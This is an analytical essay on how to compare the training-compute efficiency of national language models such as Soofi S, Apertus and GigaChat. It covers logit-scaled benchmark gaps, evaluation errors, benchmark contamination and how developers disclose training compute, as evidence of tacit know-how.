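# Compute efficiency of national language models as a measure of tacit know-how

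## National language models, training compute and tacit know-how

A language model is software that learns from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and follow instructions. It is called a national, or state-backed, model if its developer relies on substantial government money, government computers or state ownership. Governments pay for these models partly to serve languages that foreign companies neglect and partly to depend less on those companies. National models usually score lower on general benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) than models from the leading labs, which are the developers at or near the best public performance of the day. Analysts tend to express such gaps as the number of months a model is behind.

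Compute efficiency is the benchmark performance a project gets per unit of training computation. If two teams use the same amount of computation and one produces a much better model, something other than the amount of computation must explain the difference. One possible explanation is tacit know-how, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

The category of national models has no sharp boundary. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, include models built by ministries, state-backed research bodies and even private firms over which a government has enough leverage to put national objectives first. Their examples include SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages funded by Singapore's government; Apertus, a Swiss model for public-interest use; and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in the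 United Arab Emirates. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, an article on export controls and national AI capability, add the Sarvam models, which India's government supports.

Some national projects train a model from scratch, while others take someone else's published model and train it further on national data, which takes far less compute. Any measure of efficiency has to distinguish between the two, because most of the compute that went into an adapted model, and probably most of the skill, came from whoever trained the original.

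### What training consumes

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The developer has the model predict each next token, a word or part of one, in a very large body of text. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that start at random values. After each batch of text, the training software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Later stages use selected examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

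Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to trace the error back through the network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, applies this rule to DBRX, a 2024 model from the American company Databricks. DBRX is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so the calculation includes only the 36 billion parameters active for each token. Multiplying 36 billion parameters by 12 trillion tokens and by six gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

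Total training compute measures how much arithmetic a team did. Two teams with the same total can still differ in which text they used, the proportions they mixed it in, the design of their network and the settings they chose.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing the physics, and reading about it does not teach anyone to ride. The opposite of tacit knowledge is a codified method, which someone has published in enough detail for others to follow, as a paper, code or a full training recipe.

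In a 1974 study of tacit know-how, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British groups trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently developed. Written descriptions were available, but Collins found no group that had got a laser working from written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though contact did not guarantee success. Later work with one of the builders revealed part of the reason. Certain electrical leads had to be short, and some people had got this right by copying a layout without knowing that the length mattered.

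That detail complicates any simple definition of tacit knowledge, because once somebody had noticed the leads, anyone could write the rule down. So some knowledge that seems tacit at a given moment has only gone unnoticed, and some knowledge that doesn't spread is just kept secret.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi went further in a 1995 article, arguing that if nuclear weapons design stopped for long enough, the skill would die out with its holders and the weapons would become to some extent "uninvented". Designers they interviewed at the American weapons laboratories described their work as a craft that relied on judgement, for example about how far to trust a computer's predictions, and said this judgement was learned slowly from colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that Soviet scientists had detailed design information from spies, and British scientists had worked at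 Los Alamos, yet both countries needed years of further work. But both programmes also had to produce plutonium, which takes years however good the designers are, so the delay reflects resources as well as skill, a problem that also arises with language models.

Several steps in model training might be tacit in this sense. One is choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Too high a rate makes training unstable, too low a rate wastes computation, and the right value depends on the size of the model and the stage of the run. Published rules cover part of this choice, but judging a data mixture is harder to reduce to rules. A team decides how much web text, code, mathematics and text in each language to include, tests mixtures on small models, and then must guess whether the results will hold in a far larger model that it has the budget to train only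 once.

Recovering from failed training runs may also take tacit know-how. Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that hardware failures had forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months of training their OPT-175B model. When the loss rose sharply, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved copy. They also published their logbook, where a newcomer can read how the team handled each problem. That is codified knowledge of a sort, but it is less clear whether the newcomer would then recognise the next problem in time. All of these skills are only plausible candidates for tacit know-how, because practitioners keep writing down things that used to pass from person to person.

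### Months behind

Calendar lag is the time between a leading model reaching a score and another developer's model matching it. The best current figures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open-weight models as of 3 December 2026 and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first equalled or beat each one's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open model had come out by 3 December. Raschka points out that closed labs may have reached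 these scores earlier with models they kept private.

The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones depends on what is tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached in hacking and computer defence six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives an average lag on general capability of four months for the first part of 2026, up from around three months in October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

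None of these series separates national models from private ones, but they do give a minimum lag. Any national model that scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index on 3 December was at least 93 days behind.

Lag mixes budget with skill. Suppose two teams use identical methods, but one has 10²⁵ FLOP for each model and the other has a tenth of that. If methods improve for everyone at a pace that cuts the compute needed for any given score tenfold every two years, the second team will match each of the first team's scores exactly two years late, though it is equally skilled. A third team that has the full 10²⁵ FLOP but wastes half of it through poor technique will trail the first by about seven months. A fourth team with excellent technique and half the budget will trail by the same amount, so you can't tell from the lag which of the two is more skilled.

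The same difficulty arises with real models. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.0 on its capabilities index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 148.2. Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months later and scored slightly lower, although the margins of error overlap. But Epoch puts its training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP it gives for GPT-5. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot could draw on five months of newer methods. Even so, it would be odd to take the lag as a sign that Moonshot is less skilled.

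### Comparing at equal compute

The alternative is to compare models whose developers used the same amount of compute. Analysts can express a developer's shortfall as a compute-equivalent gap, the factor by which it would have to multiply its compute to match the other's results. No single published study appears to make the full comparison for national models. A fair comparison needs compute estimates, benchmark scores and rates of progress in methods, which are in separate sources. The rates of progress are needed because a model from 2026 draws on methods that were not available to a model from 2024.

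A simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows where skill would enter. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ is the price performance of hardware. That budget yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is algorithmic efficiency, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given investment yields more performance. This helps the biggest spenders too, so the leaders have advanced further by the time latecomers reach their earlier level.

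Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" for the whole conversion of dollars into performance. The comparison of national models concerns only *f*ₐ, performance per operation. Their basic model assumes that every developer has the same *f*ₐ on a given day. If tacit know-how matters much, that assumption is wrong, and two developers with equal *b* end up with different *p*.

Pilz and colleagues relax the assumption themselves. Large investors attract the top researchers and make many advances first, and they have grown reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When companies don't publish, efficiency gains spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who switch companies. Pilz and colleagues consider employee moves the most important of these. They add in a footnote that plenty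 of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale is a hard engineering problem that needs talented researchers.

All this resembles what Collins saw with the lasers, but it does not show what kind of knowledge is being passed on, because an engineer who changes employers takes both skills and secrets that could be written on a page. The account also predates the detailed technical reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since published on strong models, so written methods probably account for more of the transfer now than they did in 2023.

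### Whether money and chips are enough

A government that wants a capable language model needs to know whether it can get one by paying for hardware. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Brazil and Mexico could afford a "strategically sufficient" model, which would be below the frontier but good enough for education, legal reasoning and public administration. The paper assumes a compute budget of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, modelled on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. It prices four plans, using either H100 chips or older A100 chips for 90 or 150 days. The H100 plans cost $8–14 million and the A100 plans $19–32 million, all below a ceiling of $52 million taken from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet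 programme.

The budget covers as much compute as DeepSeek used, but the Brazilian or Mexican team would match the quality of DeepSeek's model only if it got as much out of each operation. Malagon and colleagues do not examine whether it would. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a team that needed four times DeepSeek's compute for the same result would exceed the study's cost ceiling on the 90-day H100 plan. On the cheapest plan, a team could use up to about six times DeepSeek's compute and stay within the ceiling, but on the most expensive plan only 1.6 times. These multiples are not in the study; they come from dividing its ceiling by its totals.

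The chip count also depends on a second kind of skill, keeping the chips productive. The study's formula gives about 350 H100s for 90 days (the study attaches that number to its 150-day plan), or roughly 750,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its actual run, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The plan therefore assumes a team that gets nearly four times as much work from each chip-hour as DeepSeek's engineers did. With DeepSeek's hours and the study's prices, a 90-day run would need about 1,300 chips and $55 million before import duty, slightly over the ceiling, while a 150-day run would cost about $33 million. Performance per FLOP doesn't measure this skill because it counts operations and ignores how long the chips take to perform them.

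Woodward and Rogoyski, by contrast, write that keeping pace with the frontier requires the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, "which money alone does not buy". They cite cost studies for their figures on hardware and staff but offer no evidence for this claim. It is also in some tension with another of their conclusions, that a determined state can always build last year's model because the compute needed for a fixed level of performance keeps falling. That conclusion holds only if the methods behind the fall reach the state in usable form. Perhaps they do, after a delay, as know-how is written up and published. In that case, a national team working at DeepSeek-V3's scale a year or two later should get similar scores, and a large shortfall would need explaining.

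If Pilz and colleagues are right that efficiency gains spread mainly when staff change jobs, a state can buy some know-how by hiring people who have already trained large models. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that this would work for a country with little capability of its own, because it would need a whole research workforce and could not hire that many people. They estimate that research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model. The budget for Brazil and Mexico covers chips, supporting equipment, import duty and electricity, but not salaries or failed training runs.

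## From a benchmark score to a compute-equivalent gap

Dividing a model's benchmark score by its training FLOP overstates the efficiency of almost any small model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The best model in the first part of its data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute, according to an outside estimate. Llama 2 therefore scored almost 1,800 times as many points per FLOP, but that doesn't make it the better-made model. Even a program that guesses at random would score infinitely many points per FLOP, because it uses no training compute.

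Dividing a score by compute fails partly because scores have a floor and a ceiling. Guessing alone earns 10% on a test with ten options per question, and no model can score above 100%, though errors in the questions can lower the real ceiling somewhat. Between these limits, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Each further point therefore takes more FLOP than the last, which makes models trained with less compute look more efficient. A fair measure has to put scores on a scale where a tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount wherever a model starts.

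### The calculation

Suppose two developers use the same amount of training compute and test their models on questions with ten options each. Model A gets 55% right and model B gets 46%.

The first step is to correct for guessing. If *s* is the raw score and *g* is the score from guessing, the corrected score is *y* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). With *g* at 10%, model A's 55% becomes 50% and model B's 46% becomes 40%. On tests where the model writes its own answer, such as a piece of code, guessing almost never works, so the raw score needs no correction.

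The next step is to take the logit, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A corrected score of 50% has a logit of 0 and one of 40% has a logit of −0.405, so the difference *d* is 0.405. The logit stretches the scale near both ends. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because the first increase removes a tenth of the remaining errors and the second removes half of them.

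Skipping the guessing correction distorts comparisons of weak models the most. On a ten-option test, raw scores of 19% and 28% become 10% and 20% after correction, and the logit difference is 0.81 instead of 0.51. The corrected logit is undefined for a model that scores no better than guessing, so the method does not work for such a model.

The third step relates the logit to training compute *C* by a straight line:

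logit(*y*) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*C*)

The slope *b* is the gain in logit from ten times as much compute. The intercept *a* reflects how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues take this form from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which credits earlier studies by Finnveden and Owen. Mertens and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.789 across 809 models, using a regression that also accounts for release date and developer.

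Now the logit difference can become a compute factor. If model B's developer multiplied its compute by *M*, the model's logit would rise by *b* log₁₀(*M*). To catch up with model A, that rise has to equal *d*, which gives

*M* = 10^(*d*/*b*)

With *d* = 0.405 and *b* = 0.789, the compute-equivalent gap *M* is about 3.3. Model B's developer would need about 3.3 times as much compute as model A's developer to reach the same benchmark score.

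Real models seldom have equal budgets, so the general formula adds the logarithm of the ratio between them:

log₁₀(*M*) = *d*/*b* + log₁₀(*C*_B/*C*_A)

If model B had scored 46% with twice model A's compute, the gap would double to about 6.5. With a tenth of model A's compute, the gap would be 0.33. A gap below 1 means the lower-scoring model is more efficient. In this case, model A's developer would need three times as much compute as model B's developer to reach the same score. A national model can therefore score well below a leading one and still be more compute-efficient.

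Ruan and colleagues had already expressed a model's capability in units of compute, as the number of FLOP a model from a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would need to match it. They let each model family have its own slope as well as its own intercept. If two developers' slopes differ, no single number describes the gap between them. One might be level with the other at 10²³ FLOP and well behind at 10²⁵. The formula above is weakest here because it assumes one slope for all developers. It does so mainly because few of them publish enough models of different sizes to estimate separate slopes.

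The S-shaped curve has decent support. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores that models reach at each level of compute, using several thousand models released between 2022 and 2026. It fits curves to earlier models and checks them against later ones. An S-shaped function of log compute predicted the later scores about as well as a more flexible curve did. Mertens and colleagues tried asymmetric versions of the logit and got very similar results.

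### How much depends on the slope

Because *b* is in the exponent, moderate changes to it have large effects. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope separately for ten major developers, and for the larger and smaller halves of those developers' models. The table shows the factors that result from applying each of their slopes to two pairs of corrected scores at equal compute. These factors follow from the formula and do not appear in their paper.

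| Slope *b* | Models used to estimate it | Gap between 40% and 50% | Gap between 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.467 | Major developers, larger models | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.789 | All 809 models | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.885 | Major developers, all sizes | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1.096 | Major developers, smaller models | 2.3 | 5.5 |

A ten-point difference can thus correspond to anything from a little over twice the compute to more than fifty times as much, depending on the slope and on where the two scores lie. The logit difference between 10% and 20% is exactly twice that between 40% and 50%, so every factor in the last column is the square of the one beside it. A wrong slope distorts large gaps much more than small ones.

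Even the main estimate of the slope is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.192 and a 95% range of roughly 0.41 to 1.17. Across that range, the compute-equivalent gap between scores of 40% and 50% falls from a factor of 9.6 to a factor of 2.2. The slope does seem fairly stable over time. When Mertens and colleagues let it vary by period, it rose from 0.64 for the earliest models to 0.80 for the latest, but the change was not statistically significant.

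It is unclear which slope suits a national model. The flattest, 0.467, comes from large models, whose compute figures are the least reliable because closed labs rarely disclose them. Random errors in the compute figures flatten a fitted line, so this slope may be too low, which would exaggerate every gap. But extra compute may really produce less improvement at large scale, in which case using 0.789 for a large model would understate the gap. It is probably best to calculate the gap with several slopes and trust only conclusions that hold for all of them.

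An analyst can also compare a national model with the top models trained with the same amount of compute, rather than with one particular rival. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at 10²⁴ FLOP, the top 2% of models reach about 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. This is a harsh standard, because thousands of the models behind the estimates are fine-tuned variants of someone else's base model, and the top 2% will include some that their makers tuned with the benchmark in mind.

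### When the score itself is wrong

All of this assumes the scores are accurate, but some error comes from chance. HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, has 164 problems, so a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way. Mistakes in running a test can cause much larger errors.

Soofi S, a German and English model funded by Germany's economics ministry, is the best-documented case. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that Soofi S scored only 9.8% on their first run of Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their evaluation harness, the software and settings for running benchmarks, stopped each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, which cut off long solutions before the model had stated a result. When the team removed the blank-line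 rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the score rose to 79.4%. The report doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

With *b* = 0.789, the formula converts the difference between 9.8% and 79.4% into a compute factor of about 33,000. This number is only a rough guide to scale, because the slope is for MMLU-Pro and a mathematics test would have its own. Still, anyone who compared the first Soofi S score with a rival's properly measured score would have mistaken the effect of a bad setting for a severe lack of skill.

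The usual safeguard is to run every model through the same harness, as Droste and colleagues did, but this only partly helps. The faulty settings lowered the strongest models' scores the most, presumably because those models wrote the longest solutions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, went from 5.6% to 64.0% after the correction. Soofi S scored higher both times, but the gap between them at equal compute would be 5.8 under the faulty settings and 9.6 under the corrected ones, again using the MMLU-Pro slope.

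The second Soofi S incident was contamination, meaning that test questions got into the training data. The team had built a small dataset of paraphrased questions from 25 benchmarks, intending to use only the benchmarks' training portions. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has no such portion. Its only file is labelled "train" by default, and the team's software selected files by label. So paraphrased GPQA test questions went into the last main phase of pretraining, in English and in German translation.

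This was not apparent from the scores. During that phase, Soofi S's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but the rise was gradual and scores on other benchmarks rose too, by 9.0 points on MMLU's science questions and 18.3 on HumanEval. Outsiders discovered the problem by reading the published dataset. The team then removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared.

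It is unknown how much of the 11-point rise came from contamination. If all of it did, the effect would equal a compute factor of about 25, after correcting for four-option guessing and using the same borrowed slope. The contamination was found only because Soofi S has open training data. Most developers publish no data, so outsiders could not have found the same mistake in their models. A comparison of scores may therefore penalise the projects that disclose the most.

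Deliberate training on benchmark-like data is harder to judge. Droste and colleagues intentionally used paraphrased practice questions, and they point to similar data in Nemotron 3 and in Olmo 3, an open American model. This is legitimate, but it may raise scores on familiar tests more than it raises ability. Soofi S scores higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval, which has been public since 2021 (73.8% to 72.2%), but lower on LBPP, a coding test designed with contamination in mind (31.0% to 38.1%). LBPP is also harder, so contamination is only one possible reason for the reversal. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of inflated scores among leading models on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

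Closed models raise a different difficulty because outsiders cannot check their scores. GigaChat is a family of Russian models from SaluteDevices, part of the group of the majority state-owned bank Sber. The developers' paper, *GigaChat Family* (2025), reports HumanEval scores of 37.8% for the newer of two small open models and 87.1% for the closed GigaChat 2 MAX. In issue 417 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark called this "an improbably big jump" and was suspicious of the closed models.

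The jump is less strange given that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, gets 85.4% in the same table. The odd result is the low score of the open GigaChat, which uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token. The model page *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reports 90.9% on HumanEval for a later GigaChat with downloadable weights. If that score holds up, the developers can evidently build models in that range. None of this verifies the 87.1%, and the developers acknowledge that outsiders can't replicate the results of their closed models. A compute-equivalent gap based on the 87.1% would be only as reliable as the developers' own report.

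### One benchmark or many

The open GigaChat also shows how much the gap can depend on the choice of test. It trails Qwen 2.5 7B by 48 points on HumanEval but beats it on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by 76.2% to 63.6%. WinoGrande has two options per question, so correcting for guessing widens that lead to 52% against 27%. Gaps calculated from these two tests would therefore favor different models.

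Pooling many benchmarks reduces this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it uses the same S-shaped curve as before. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

where σ is the inverse of the logit, *C*_m is the model's capability (not its compute), *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b says how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results, and since many models have taken several of the same tests, it can place models on one scale even if they have no test in common. Taking the logit of one benchmark score, as in the calculation above, is roughly the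 special case with a single test.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of α_b with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A ten-percentage-point difference in score therefore corresponds to a much larger ECI gap on WeirdML, which a plain average of percentages does not reflect. The ECI's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

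Some evidence suggests that pooled scores measure something real. Ho and colleagues used them to predict time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, which the research group METR had measured separately. Pooled scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Ruan and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across 77 base models, and three factors explained about 97%.

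Converting a difference in ECI into a compute factor also requires a slope, which is no more certain than the previous one. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, on their original scale.

Epoch AI lists two models with nearly equal compute but different scores on its ECI scale. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 145.0. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b eleven days later, with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 140.6. The Llama slopes can be converted only roughly to the current ECI scale, but doing so puts the compute-equivalent gap at a factor of two to five. Neither Epoch AI nor Ho and colleagues publish such a figure. The 90% intervals for the two scores, 142 to 152 and 135 to 147, overlap, so it isn't certain that Alibaba's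 developers were more efficient.

The index has further drawbacks for national models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and it concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier. A national model that few outsiders have tested may not qualify. Epoch AI also warns in its *FAQ* that specialised models can get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field, which could apply to a model built mainly for one language. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and draws on independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers publishing only their best results, but it concedes that this does not help when a developer has optimised a model for the benchmarks.

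### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training, the later stages of training. Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S and all its competitors as base models, whereas the ECI mostly covers post-trained ones. Comparing scores across the two kinds of model can create a false gap, and the size of the error depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already come close to the best post-trained scores for their compute on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but fall far short on MATH and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

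The difference between base and post-trained models can matter even on MMLU-Pro. The developers' page for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives its predecessor, version 3.1, a score of 68.0% as a base model and 76.7% after post-training. If they ran both tests in the same way, post-training raised the score as much as multiplying the pretraining compute by 3.8 would, at a slope of 0.789. An analyst who compared the base version of one model with the post-trained version of another would count all of that gain as a difference in efficiency.

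Comparing base models with base models seems cleaner, because the compute estimate usually covers little beyond pretraining. Ruan and colleagues also restricted their main analysis to base models, to avoid the complications of instruction tuning. But a base model may score low only because it has not yet learned how to answer test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that larger base models quite often scored lower than smaller ones, while the best post-trained scores rose much more steadily with compute.

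*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that support the same conclusion. Models with lower loss at the end of pretraining scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers. Loss predicted these scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning began. So the benefits of good pretraining last into the finished model, but they are easiest to see when all models receive the same later training. In practice, later training differs between developers, and a well-funded lab can spend far more on it than a national project can.

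Finished models may also differ in how much compute they use to answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of working first, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Mertens and colleagues left such models out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute used while answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so a comparison that includes them has to hold the length of reasoning constant or attribute part of the gap to the extra compute used for each answer.

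## Counting training compute, and who discloses it

The compute-equivalent gap depends on the ratio between two amounts of training compute, so an error in either amount carries over to the gap. Analysts can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. When a developer publishes enough information for both methods, outsiders can check one estimate against the other.

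### Counting from the model

The first method, which Epoch AI applied to DBRX, counts six operations per active parameter per token. For Soofi S, Droste and colleagues report 3.2 billion active parameters and 26.68 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the model's total of 31.6 billion parameters by mistake would give about ten times as much. There is also some doubt about whether to count the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to the numbers inside the network. Including them raises the active count to 3.6 billion and the result to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

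The rule also omits the work done in a network's attention layers to compare each token with the tokens before it, because this work depends on the length of the text and not on the number of parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated with a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the network.

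Nearly all of that 7% difference comes from attention. The program counts every pairing of tokens within a 4,096-token passage, although a model that processes text from left to right needs only about half of them. Counting half would give roughly 6.5 × 10²⁴. Applying the same reasoning to Soofi S's published dimensions adds as much as 9% to the simple count. About a third of that increase comes from the last 0.4% of the tokens, which the team used in sequences of about a million tokens to train the model to handle long documents.

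Errors of this size hardly matter when the gaps are factors of two or more. Using one method for every model is still best, and the simple formula is the practical choice because few developers publish anything more detailed. The figures in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) follow it exactly, for example 1.8 × 10²² FLOP for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

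### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak that they actually achieved. Droste and colleagues report about 253,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips and say that they trained in a 16-bit number format. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only to networks in which half the numbers are zero.) At full speed, the chips would have performed

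253,000 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁴ operations.

The count from the model was 5.1 × 10²³, so Soofi S used about 25% of the chips' peak, or 28% with the embeddings included. That is low but believable, because the chips in a mixture-of-experts model must keep sending tokens to one another and do little arithmetic while they wait.

For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues report around 6 million hours on GH200 chips, whose 16-bit peak is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Combined with their FLOP figure, this implies a utilisation of 32%. The hours are consistent with their reported speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, at which 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million chip-hours. But the 6 million excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. The team estimates that a realistic run, with overheads, would occupy 4,096 chips for about 90 days, or 8.8 million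 chip-hours. Utilisation over that whole period would be 21%.

So the hardware method works well when a developer reports chip-hours and something close to the real utilisation, and badly when an outsider has to guess. Suppose Droste and colleagues had published only that they used up to 512 B200s between 24 March and 13 May 2026. An outsider who multiplied 512 chips by 50 days and assumed 40% utilisation, a reasonable guess for a well-run project, would get 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the count from the model. Most of the error would come from assuming that all 512 chips ran for the whole period, and the rest from the assumed utilisation. If the outsider also assumed the team had used an 8-bit format, which has twice the peak throughput, the estimate would double.

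### What state-backed projects disclose

The table lists the main quantities for some of the better-known national models. The last column applies the simple formula to the developers' rounded figures. A dash means the number is not among the developer's headline figures, though it may be in a training log.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Developer's FLOP figure | 6 × parameters × tokens |
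|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | 70bn | 15tn | 6m (GH200) | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Soofi S (Germany, 2026) | 3.2bn | 26.7tn | 253,000 (B200) | – | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM-9B (EU, 2024) | 9.2bn | 4tn | – | – | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| ALIA-40B (Spain, 2025) | 40bn | 9.4tn | – | – | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B (UAE, 2023) | 180bn | 3.5tn | 7m (A100) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
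| K2-V2 (UAE, 2025) | 70bn | 12tn | – | – | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan, 2024) | 172bn | 2.1tn | – | – | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea, 2026) | 23bn | 11tn | – | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 (South Korea, 2026) | 33bn | 10tn | – | – | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open (South Korea, 2026) | 12bn | 19.7tn | – | – | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Sarvam 105B (India, 2026) | 10.3bn | 12tn | – | – | 7.4 × 10²³ |
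| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview (Russia, 2025) | 36bn | 14tn | – | – | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 2 MAX (Russia, 2025) | – | – | – | – | not possible |

Most of these projects publish enough for the first method. They release the weights, from which anyone can count the parameters, and usually state the number of training tokens. The exception is GigaChat 2 MAX, a closed model with no published parameter or token count, so its benchmark scores can't be used to compare compute efficiency.

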